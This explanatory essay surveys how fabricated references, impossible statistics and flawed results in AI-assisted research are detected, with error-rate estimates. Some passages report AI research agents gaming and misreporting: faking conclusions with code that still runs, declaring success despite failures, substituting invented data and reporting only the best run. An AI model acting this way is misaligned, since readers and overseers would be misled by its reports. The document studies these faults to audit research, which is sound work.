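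The program classified 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated. These appeared in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in January and early February 2026. News articles reported a twelvefold rise, which seems to be the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, since the share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

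The program's precision was 91 per cent, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged probably do exist. The researchers validated their method on 500 records, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). If the program had flagged all 500, the precision estimate has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, which puts the number of invented references at roughly 3,600 to 3,800. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at the health-evidence organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter leaves out considerable detail about the method.

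The references that the program missed are a bigger uncertainty. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the validation did not measure what share of fabricated references the program catches. The survey also skipped about 28 million references because they had no PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so most of the invented references are probably among those skipped. A commenter at Retraction Watch suspects that many of the fakes in the survey had an identifier only because a publisher's software had attached the nearest match. The same commenter searched reference lists for the placeholder names "Doe J" and "Smith J" together and found more than 300 suspicious articles. The figure of one in 277 is therefore more likely too low than too high, at least for the papers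 the survey covered.

The survey could not determine who or what invented the references. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have reached print. But CIDRAP also reports signs of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers from 2025 that together contained 15 invented references.

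### What an invented reference says about the result

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, write that references usually give credit, supply background, justify a method or help to interpret the data. Most do not support a paper's own findings. For example, citing a nonexistent paper in the introduction to a drug trial does not change the patients' outcomes.

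Review articles are the main exception, because the cited papers are their data. If a review reports that five of 100 articles mention a certain side effect of a drug, but a chatbot invented those five articles, the finding has no basis. In the *Lancet* survey, review articles were 57 per cent more likely than other papers to contain a fabricated reference.

Editors disagree about what to do with papers that contain invented references. In a commentary published with the survey, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued for retracting any such paper, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction is more proportionate when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, as in many of the cases. About 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two, but in one paper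 18 of the 30 references were invented. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers by the time of the survey, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked it, and someone who didn't check the references may not have checked the tables either, which is a good reason to examine the rest of the paper more closely. But we don't know how much more often papers with invented references have wrong results, because the survey did not cover their findings.

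A reference can also exist but not support the sentence that cites it. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis in which almost 17 per cent of the quotations in medical papers were inaccurate, about half of them seriously. A database lookup can't find these errors, so somebody has to read both papers.

### Arithmetic on the reported numbers

A checker can test some results using only the numbers printed in the paper. The simplest such test is GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which Nick Brown and James Heathers described in *The GRIM Test* (2017). It works for averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

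Suppose 25 people each give one whole-number answer. Their total must also be a whole number, so possible means are 1/25 = 0.04 apart. A reported mean of 3.47 would require a total of 86.75. The nearest whole totals, 86 and 87, give means of 3.44 and 3.48, so rounding can't explain the reported value.

Before calling this an error, the checker should ask whether everybody answered. The largest number of answers below 25 that can give a mean of 3.47 is 19 (66/19 ≈ 3.474), so at least six people would have had to skip the question. The checker also has to know how many questions went into the mean. If each of the 25 people answered four questions and the mean covers all 100 answers, possible means are 0.01 apart, so every two-decimal mean is possible.

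With 25 whole-number answers, only a quarter of all two-decimal numbers are possible means. A mean with decimals made up at random would therefore fail the GRIM test 75 per cent of the time, and three such means would all pass only about 1.6 per cent of the time (0.25³). With 100 answers or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so GRIM can't detect invented ones.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy scores in machine learning, because a program gets a whole number of test questions right. A score of 86.5 per cent on 150 questions is impossible, because 129 correct answers give 86.0 per cent and 130 give 86.7. Averaging over several runs puts the possible scores closer together, and large test sets make the check useless.

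*Statcheck* is a free program that recomputes *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It can be calculated from two numbers that papers usually print, the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. If a paper reports *t*(28) = 1.70, *p* = .03, statcheck calculates a *p*-value of about .10, so the paper presents a nonsignificant result as significant. The program reads only results in the standard format of psychology journals, so it can't check most papers in other fields.

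Both checks find many errors in papers written without AI. Of the 71 recent psychology papers that Brown and Heathers could test with GRIM, 36 had at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 papers, received nine datasets, and confirmed an error in every one. For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016), Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran statcheck on papers from 1985 to 2013. Half of those with testable results had at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that may have changed a conclusion about significance.

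In AI-generated papers, these checks are good at catching numbers that a model wrote without calculating them. They can also catch a number copied from the wrong run, if that run had a different sample size. They can't detect a fake dataset that a model generated and then analysed correctly, because the means of invented rows are still arithmetically possible. A real accuracy score is also arithmetically possible, so the checks can't detect that an agent picked it as the best of 50.

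### What the workflow record adds

The workflow record can reveal those faults. Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps an automated auditor find the four faults they had studied in research agents. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The agents rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers planted those faults. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

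The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, given written rules for each fault. It checked every project once using only the paper and once using the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Catch rate, paper alone | False-alarm rate, paper alone | Catch rate, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
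| Leaking test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best run | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51.4 per cent of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0 per cent of the time with the logs and code. These figures come from the September 2025 version of the study. Liu and colleagues give 53.7 and 81.5 per cent, which come from a 2026 version.

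False alarms are still a serious problem. If the four checks made mistakes independently, about 77 per cent of sound projects would fail at least one. A newer model would probably do better, but a journal that rejected every paper this auditor flagged would reject most of its sound papers.

The evidence that exposes a fault is in a different place for each:

- **Easy benchmarks.** The planning files show which datasets the agent could have used. A reader of the paper sees only the ones that it chose.
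- **Leakage.** The code shows where the program splits the data and which part it passes to training.
- **Metrics.** The instructions and the plan show which measure the agent was supposed to use, and when it settled on another. Agent Laboratory's logs cleared it of one suspicion here, because it had fixed its choice of measure during planning, before it had any results to flatter.
- **Best run only.** The log lists every run. An auditor can count them and compare their scores with the one in the paper.

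The code and logs also revealed Agent Laboratory's data swaps, which readers would not always have suspected from the results alone. One paper based on artificial data reported an accuracy of 66 per cent, which looked normal because reversed labels in the test data limited even a perfect program to about 70 per cent.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. They warn that their method may fail against deliberate concealment or anything the logs don't record. A dishonest author could edit the logs to hide a fault, just as Luo and colleagues edited logs to plant one. A record is harder to fake if the computing platform writes it automatically and the agent has no permission to change it.

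### Running the code again

An auditor who has a paper's code and data can run the code and check whether the output matches the paper's numbers, which is called *computational reproduction*. It catches numbers that the code never produced, results that depend on a lucky random seed, and missing files.

*Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline from human research. It covers 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85 per cent of the results were fully reproducible, yet about a quarter of the studies had coding errors. A result can be reproducible and still wrong, because faulty code usually gives the same wrong answer every time it runs.

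This limitation is worse for AI-generated research. *Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes agents whose code runs even though the conclusion is fabricated. The agents silently shrink datasets, cut training short, or replace the component that is supposed to learn with one that looks up the answer. Rerunning such code reproduces the paper's results, so the auditor also has to read the code and compare it with the method the paper describes.

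AI agents can now do much of the rerunning. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the code and data of published papers and asked questions they could answer only by getting the code to work. The best agent initially solved 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 95 per cent with corrected grading. The model's score depended heavily on the software used to run it. Before the corrections, Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent with the benchmark's own agent program and 78 per cent with Claude Code.

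CORE-Bench included only papers whose code was known to work, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would notice when a paper fails to reproduce. Brodeur and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this by assigning 288 researchers to teams that checked social science papers without AI, with its help, or by guiding a chatbot that did most of the work. The human-only teams had a success rate at reproducing results 57 percentage points higher than the chatbot-led teams, and found about one more major error per team. The chatbots were much weaker than today's agents, so the gap has probably narrowed a lot. More surprisingly, the human-only teams also found more major errors than the teams with AI assistance.

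Rebuilding an experiment without the original code is harder. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tested agents on this with 20 machine-learning papers, and the best agent completed 21 per cent of the graded steps. On a subset of three papers, doctoral researchers reached 41 per cent after 48 hours of work, compared with 27 per cent for the best model tested. Current agents would surely do better than these early-2025 scores, since they often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Even the doctoral researchers scored below half, so a failed attempt to rebuild an experiment may only mean that the paper left out a detail.

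An agent's report that a rerun succeeded is not enough to show that it did. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous research with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, three of which failed. One recurring fault was that the agents declared success despite obvious failures. An auditor who delegates a rerun should ask for the output files and compare a few numbers by hand.

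### Fresh data and independent replication

Testing a finished program on data created after its makers chose it removes the benefit of lucky selection. If the luckiest of 20 random guessers scores 59 out of 100, it will average 50 on new questions. A hundred new questions are too few to tell skill from luck, because chance typically moves such a score by about five points in either direction. With 1,000 questions, the typical error falls to 1.6 percentage points, so a real score of 59 per cent would stand out.

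Scores can fall on fresh data even when nobody cherry-picked. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs' ranking stayed mostly the same, and the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures. A fair check therefore compares the new method with an older one on the same fresh data. If the new method's claimed advantage disappears, it probably came from selection or leakage.

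*Independent replication* means that other researchers repeat the study and collect their own data. It is the only check here with a good chance of catching an error made before anyone recorded a number, such as the use of the wrong drug in the ecstasy experiment. It is also by far the most expensive, and a single failed replication is hard to interpret.

Human studies often fail to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). While 97 per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, only 36 per cent of the replications did, and the average effect in the replications was about half as large. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, mostly with much larger samples, and found a significant effect in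 the original direction in 13 of them (62 per cent).

If 40 per cent of a set of AI-generated psychology papers failed to replicate, that would be no worse than the record of human-written papers. Researchers would have to replicate comparable human papers under the same rules before blaming the failures on AI.

### Why detectors of AI-written text don't help much

Some editors run manuscripts through programs that estimate whether a language model wrote the text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract, then ran the rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that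 rewords text to evade detectors.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| Recent abstracts, reworded by Gemini | 80% | 49% |
| Recent abstracts, written anew by Gemini from the article | 97% | 85% |
| Gemini's versions of recent abstracts after the humanizer | 3% | 4% |

The detectors flagged none of the 306 older abstracts and most of the unaltered machine text. Nobody knows how many of the flagged recent abstracts were false alarms, because some may have been written with AI. Pangram flagged 27 per cent of recent theology abstracts and 2 per cent of recent chemistry abstracts. That gap could reflect differences in AI use or in writing style, since abstracts with more long and academic words tended to score higher.

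Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not find flawed results, because its score depends on wording, which doesn't reveal whether the data are real. A researcher who ran a careful experiment and asked a model to polish the abstract has a good chance of being flagged, while someone who invented the data will almost certainly pass if they wrote the text by hand or spent a few minutes with a humanizer. Karr and colleagues suggest treating a detector's score as weak evidence at most, alongside drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work.

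### A checklist applied to one paper

A hypothetical AI-generated paper describes a program that sorts patients' messages to a clinic into urgent and routine. It reports that the program sorted 86.5 per cent of 150 real messages correctly, compared with 80.0 per cent for the clinic's existing software. It also reports that 25 nurses rated the program's usefulness at 3.47 out of 5 on average, significantly above the midpoint of 3 (*t*(18) = 2.15, *p* = .045). An editor might check the paper as follows.

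1. **References (minutes).** Of 40 references, 34 match their database records and five have a wrong year or DOI. One cannot be found anywhere. The paper cites it only for background, so the editor asks for a correction and decides to look closely at everything else.
2. **Arithmetic (minutes).** A mean of 3.47 is impossible for 25 nurses. But in this kind of test the degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of answers, so 18 implies that only 19 nurses answered, and 3.47 is possible for 19. The *p*-value is right as well. The paper should have mentioned the six missing answers, but the numbers are genuine. The accuracy score has no such excuse, because no whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives 86.5 per cent.
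3. **Logs and code (hours).** The editor asks for the workflow record and searches it for 86.5. The score comes from a run on 200 messages, of which the program got 173 right. According to the log, the file of real messages had failed to load, so the agent wrote 200 artificial messages from templates. The log also lists 30 versions of the program, all scored on the test messages.
4. **Rerun (hours).** The authors' code gives 86.5 per cent again, which confirms only where the number came from. When the editor's technical reviewer repairs the loading error and runs all 30 versions on the 150 real messages, the best one gets 125 right, or 83.3 per cent. The existing software gets 120.
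5. **Fresh data (weeks).** Five extra correct answers could easily be luck, especially for the best of 30 versions. The clinic labels 1,000 new messages. The best version gets 803 right and the existing software 801. A true advantage of 6.5 percentage points would have meant about 65 more correct answers, far more than chance could plausibly hide.

The editor rejects the paper at this point, so nobody has to pay for a replication at a second clinic. A text detector would have added nothing, because the authors had already disclosed that an AI system wrote the paper.

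## How often AI-assisted papers are wrong

Nobody seems to have thoroughly checked a random sample of AI-assisted papers, so there is no direct figure for how often they are wrong. Researchers have instead measured error rates in published papers in general, and in proofs and calculations that AI systems produced for a test. These rates range from 2 per cent to more than 80 per cent, largely because they count different things. Tests built to provoke failure, such as SciIntegrity-Bench, don't show how often AI-assisted papers are wrong, because its 34 per cent figure comes from tasks that nobody could have completed honestly.

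### Published AI research

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 for *To Err Is Human* (December 2025) and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The checker looks only for mistakes on points that have a definite right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps and tables that contradict the text. A second pass removes false alarms and marks a mistake as "potentially substantive" if it might change a result or mislead a typical reader.

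| Venue | Papers | Mistakes flagged per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2025 | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% |
| TMLR, 2022–2025 | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% |
| All | 2,500 | 4.66 | 27% |

The flagged mistakes varied greatly in importance, though most were minor. In one paper, the text gave 500 optimisation steps and a table gave 1,000. In another, on optimal control, a single invalid step in probability theory undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

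To measure precision, the researchers examined by hand all 316 flags in 60 papers that each had at least one potentially substantive flag. They confirmed 263, or 83.2 per cent. To measure the catch rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and the checker found 60 per cent of them. Both percentages refer to individual errors rather than papers.

Of the 4.66 flags per paper, about 3.9 should be real, given a measured precision of 0.832. If those are 60 per cent of all the mistakes, the average paper has roughly 6.5. This estimate assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, and that the precision measured on 60 papers with serious flags holds for the rest.

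The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of the papers, but this figure means little because even a flawless paper would have a good chance of being flagged. The 60 papers examined by hand had 53 false flags, an average of nearly one each. The figures for substantive mistakes are more useful but still uncertain, because people disagree about what is substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker classified 76 as substantive and the human reviewers 86, with 62 in both groups.

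These error rates are for the literature as a whole. Many of the papers predate ChatGPT, and the researchers did not record which authors had used AI. Flagged mistakes at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and the rise persisted when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper. AI-assisted writing could be one cause and more hurried authors another, but the data can't separate the two. The study is most useful as a baseline. If the same checker found potentially substantive mistakes in 30 per cent of a set of AI-generated machine-learning papers, that would be about normal for the field.

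### Proofs of unpublished theorems

First Proof, the series of tests that began with ten lemmas in February 2026, uses results that mathematicians have proved but not published. Experts can therefore compare an AI system's proof with an existing one that the system can't look up.

In the February batch, experts judged about five of OpenAI's ten answers correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, according to Liu. *First Proof* (2026) describes its list of problems as not yet a benchmark and sets no rules about human help. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* reports that people at the company chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, so OpenAI's score reflects human selection as well as the model's work.

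The June batch was stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four systems themselves and had at least two specialists referee each of the 39 resulting proofs. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only repairs so routine that the referee would not need to see them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof, but *From Solvers to Research* cautions that this is the combined result of four systems and not a 70 per cent score for any of them. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's total at six or seven.

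The referees often saw proofs that were meticulous in the routine parts but rushed in the hardest step. Some appealed to "standard arguments" for that step, and some cited papers that did not contain the result. A referee with little time should probably start with the hardest step.

About 30 experts graded proofs from five systems in the October batch without knowing which system had written each one, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). This time the organisers took points off for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct proofs for ProofCouncil (an academic system that combines several companies' models), seven for GPT-6 Astra alone, four for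 MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize, which used an open-weight model.

Siege's result shows that a system's solve rate doesn't measure how often its submitted proofs are wrong. Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. It solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra (30 per cent against 70), but its proofs failed only somewhat more often (40 per cent against 30). Readers of finished papers need the failure rate, because problems the system gave up on never become papers.

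A model's error rate can overstate or understate the error rate of real papers, depending on what authors do before they submit. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 50 are wrong, and the author discards any that a checker flags. If the checker flags 60 per cent of the wrong proofs and 5 per cent of the correct ones, 20 wrong proofs and about 48 correct ones remain. The error rate falls from 50 to about 30 per cent without any improvement in the model.

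The problems are also presumably harder than an ordinary lemma in an AI-assisted paper. Before choosing the ten problems for the June batch, the organisers tried the candidates on several models, which solved none of those ten. Ten problems is also a small sample, so three failures are compatible with a long-run failure rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Pooling the batches would give a larger sample, but the problems and the grading both changed between June and October.

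Failures are much rarer on familiar material. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, using only what came earlier in the book for each proof. An AI judge checked the proofs for logical defects, and two experts reviewed every proof it marked as wrong and a sample of the others. They counted between seven and ten faulty proofs per run, or 1.5 to 2.2 per cent. No proposition had a faulty proof in all three runs, and the errors tended to be in propositions with long traditional proofs. The judge found no errors in proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Euclid's theorems are all true and were surely in the models' training data, so these rates are closer to a lower limit than to what a researcher should expect.

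### Conjectures drawn at random

Companies announce the problems their models solved, so the announcements are a poor guide to how often the models fail. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues avoided this bias by drawing 200 recent mathematics preprints at random and taking one open conjecture from each. They gave every conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and passed those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. Every model could answer "unresolved", and the instructions for the first attempt said that a faulty proof was far worse than honestly admitting failure.

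The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples and left 75 conjectures unresolved. A new instance of the model that produced each answer then reviewed it, and 84 per cent of the 125 answers passed. No expert checked the answers, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading either number as a rate of solved problems.

The 16 per cent that failed review is also an unreliable measure of the error rate, because a model that makes a mistake may well accept the same mistake when it reviews the proof. All 17 answers from GPT-6 Astra Pro, the strongest model, passed, which could mean that it made no errors or that it failed to detect them.

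Some of the answers that passed may also refute a conjecture only as written, not as intended. One counterexample was a graph with a single vertex, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. Whether such an answer counts as an error depends on whether the question is about the logic or the mathematical claim, much as with a Lean proof of the wrong statement. The models may also have had help from the literature. In nine cases where they gave a proof, somebody had already settled the conjecture in a later preprint, and only three of the nine answers included an independent argument.

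### Physics calculations

The lowest error rate for research-level work comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Most adapt a known technique to a new case. Answers had to be numbers that would be hard to guess, and a program compared them with the specialists' own.

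With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right in a single run, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. On the same problems, Opus 5.5 got 4 wrong, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 16 wrong, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 23 wrong and GLM 5.3 got 29 wrong. Error rates therefore ranged from 2 to 58 per cent, depending on the model. In one case, Gemini and GLM took formulas from a paper about five dimensions and applied them unchanged to a four-dimensional problem, an error much like the wrong starting formula in Schwartz's project.

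At first Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues took these back to the specialists, the errors were in the human solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. The specialists' first answers were therefore wrong more often than Astra's, even though each specialist had chosen a problem from their own field. The answer key could contain more errors, because a mistake that Astra also made would not have shown up as a disagreement.

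Getting the final number right is easier than getting a whole paper right. Nobody graded the derivations, and someone else had already chosen the problem and stated it precisely. A paper also usually depends on more than one calculation. If it needed ten like these, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, all ten would be right about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰).

The table below compares the main figures. Its first row comes from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which agents wrote complete papers on open research problems.

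| Source | What counted as an error | Rate | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Into the Unknown* | AI-generated paper not supported by the agent's own files | 114 of 135 (84%) | A language model; another was about twice as lenient |
| First Proof, October | GPT-6 Astra proof scoring below 0.5 | 3 of 10 | Two or three expert referees per proof |
| *To Err Is Human* | Published paper with a potentially substantive mistake | 24–36%, by venue | GPT-5; people checked the flags in 60 papers |
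| Jenne and colleagues | Proposed proof or counterexample that failed review | 16% of 125 | The model that wrote it, in a new session |
| Chandra and colleagues | Wrong final number from GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 50 | A program, using specialists' answers |
| Li and colleagues | Faulty proof of a theorem in Euclid by Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5–2.2% of 465 | An AI judge, with two experts |

Only the first row covers complete AI-generated papers, and the strictness of its judge is the most in doubt. The figures from First Proof, the physics calculations and Euclid are better measured, but they cover only parts of papers, and people had already confirmed that a correct answer existed.

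### Three withdrawals in 722

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts, or 0.4 per cent, within a day of releasing them. This figure includes only manuscripts with a fatal flaw that somebody found by reading closely, and that OpenAI withdrew instead of repairing, so it is not the error rate of the release.

Very different releases could lead to the same number of withdrawn papers. These invented cases assume that readers find 80 per cent of the fatal flaws in whatever they examine closely, and that OpenAI withdraws every paper in which they find one.

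| Papers with a fatal flaw | Papers examined closely | Expected withdrawals out of 722 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1% | 2.9 |

The last case is far-fetched, given how many of the main results have Lean proofs, but the withdrawals alone can't rule it out. They show only that at least 0.4 per cent of the manuscripts had arguments that failed, and that figure will tend to rise as more people read the papers.

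The error rate for this release depends on what counts as an error and how closely the papers are checked. By 10 October, when Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts, which raises the share with a known problem from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent. An automated reviewer later found mistakes in all 11 of the preprints it examined, though their main conclusions held after revision.

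The three withdrawals are not independent either. All three resulted from the same wrong sign, so they are evidence of one error that spread. None of the three papers had a Lean proof, and the denominator for an error rate among unformalised papers would be smaller than 722.

Journals retract fewer than one paper in a thousand, while GPT-5 flagged a potentially substantive mistake in roughly one in four ICLR papers. Many of those mistakes would deserve only a correction, but the gap is so wide that retraction counts must also miss most serious errors.

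### Auditing a random sample

A better estimate requires somebody to choose papers without knowing whether they are wrong. Suppose an editor draws 60 papers at random from a large collection, and experts check all of them thoroughly and find no errors. The collection could still contain some. If a share *p* of its papers is wrong, the chance that all 60 papers in the sample are sound is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰.

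If 2 per cent of papers contain errors, the chance that a random sample of about 60 contains none is about 30 per cent. If 5 per cent do, the chance is just under 5 per cent. An editor whose experts find no errors in such a sample can therefore rule out error rates above about 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but nothing lower. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of papers checked, so lowering it to 1 per cent would require the experts to check about 300 papers and find no errors.

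If reviewers find errors in a sample of papers, the estimated error rate is the share of the sample that is wrong. Six flawed papers in 60 give an estimate of 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 20 per cent.

The method assumes that the sample is random and that the experts catch every flawed paper. If they catch only 80 per cent, finding no flawed papers in a sample of 60 rules out error rates above about 6 per cent rather than 5. A non-random sample is a worse problem because no formula can correct for it. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output that they checked, but this would put an upper limit on the error rate of all the output only if they had chosen that part at random. An error in a shared lemma can also make every paper that uses it wrong, so for OpenAI's release it would be safer to sample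 the 372 families than the 722 manuscripts.

Auditing a sample of 60 manuscripts would take a lot of expert time but is feasible. At two weeks per manuscript, one expert could check the sample in a little over two years, compared with 28 years for the whole release. Sixty experts could check the sample in two weeks.

### Correcting a flag rate

A language model can check every paper in a collection, but the share that it flags is not the share that is wrong. If somebody has measured its catch rate *c* and its false-alarm rate *f*, simple algebra removes the distortion. With a true share *p* of flawed papers, the share flagged is

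*q* = *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose a checker flags 20 per cent of papers, and tests have shown that it catches 60 per cent of flawed papers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. Then

*p* = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 0.27,

so about 27 per cent of the papers are flawed. In a collection of 1,000, that means 273 flawed papers, of which the checker flags 164, and 727 sound ones, of which it flags 36. The flags add up to 200, as they should.

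Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It assumes that the checker performs on the new papers as it did when it was tested, and the estimate can change a lot if it doesn't. If the true catch rate is 40 per cent because real errors are subtler than planted ones, the estimate rises from 27 to 43 per cent. If the checker wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound papers instead of 5, the estimate falls to 20 per cent. If it wrongly flags 20 per cent, the estimate falls to zero, because all of its flags could be false alarms.

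This calculation can't be applied reliably to *To Err Is Human*, because its 60 per cent catch rate is a share of individual errors and nobody measured how many sound papers get a false substantive flag. The checker flagged 23.8 per cent of ICLR papers. With the invented rates above, that would mean about 34 per cent have a substantive mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, it would mean about 10 per cent do. We can't tell which estimate is closer until somebody runs the checker on papers that experts have certified as free of substantive mistakes.

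### Estimating what two checkers both missed

A second checker makes it possible to estimate what share of errors the first one finds. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose two checkers read the same set of papers. Anna finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. Ben has found 20 of Anna's 40, so his catch rate seems to be about one half. If his 30 errors are half of the total, there are 60 altogether:

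40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Between them they have found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that every reported error is real and that Ben is as likely to find an error Anna missed as one she found. The second assumption is rarely true, because some errors are easier for everybody to find. When both checkers find the easy ones, their lists overlap more, which makes their catch rates look higher than they are and the number of unseen errors look too small.

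In the worst case, there are errors that neither Anna nor Ben could ever find, for instance because the evidence is in log files that they never see. If the papers contain another 40 errors of this kind, the two lists do not change, so the formula still gives 60 errors with 10 unseen, when there are actually 100 with 50 unseen.

Language models share blind spots, as the 72 errors that all 11 models missed in the numerical-analysis preprints showed. Two models' lists can therefore give at best a rough minimum for the number of errors. A human specialist and a model would be a better pair, and someone who reruns the code would be better still at finding errors that are not on the page. If the checkers look for different things, such as one reading only the algebra and the other only the statistics, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of unseen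 errors.

An audit of the papers that both checkers passed can reveal kinds of error that neither can detect. If 950 papers pass and experts find flaws in three of 60 chosen at random, about 48 of the 950 are probably flawed. With only three flawed papers found, the true number could be as low as 10 or as high as 130, but unlike the estimate from the two lists, this one includes errors that neither checker could detect.
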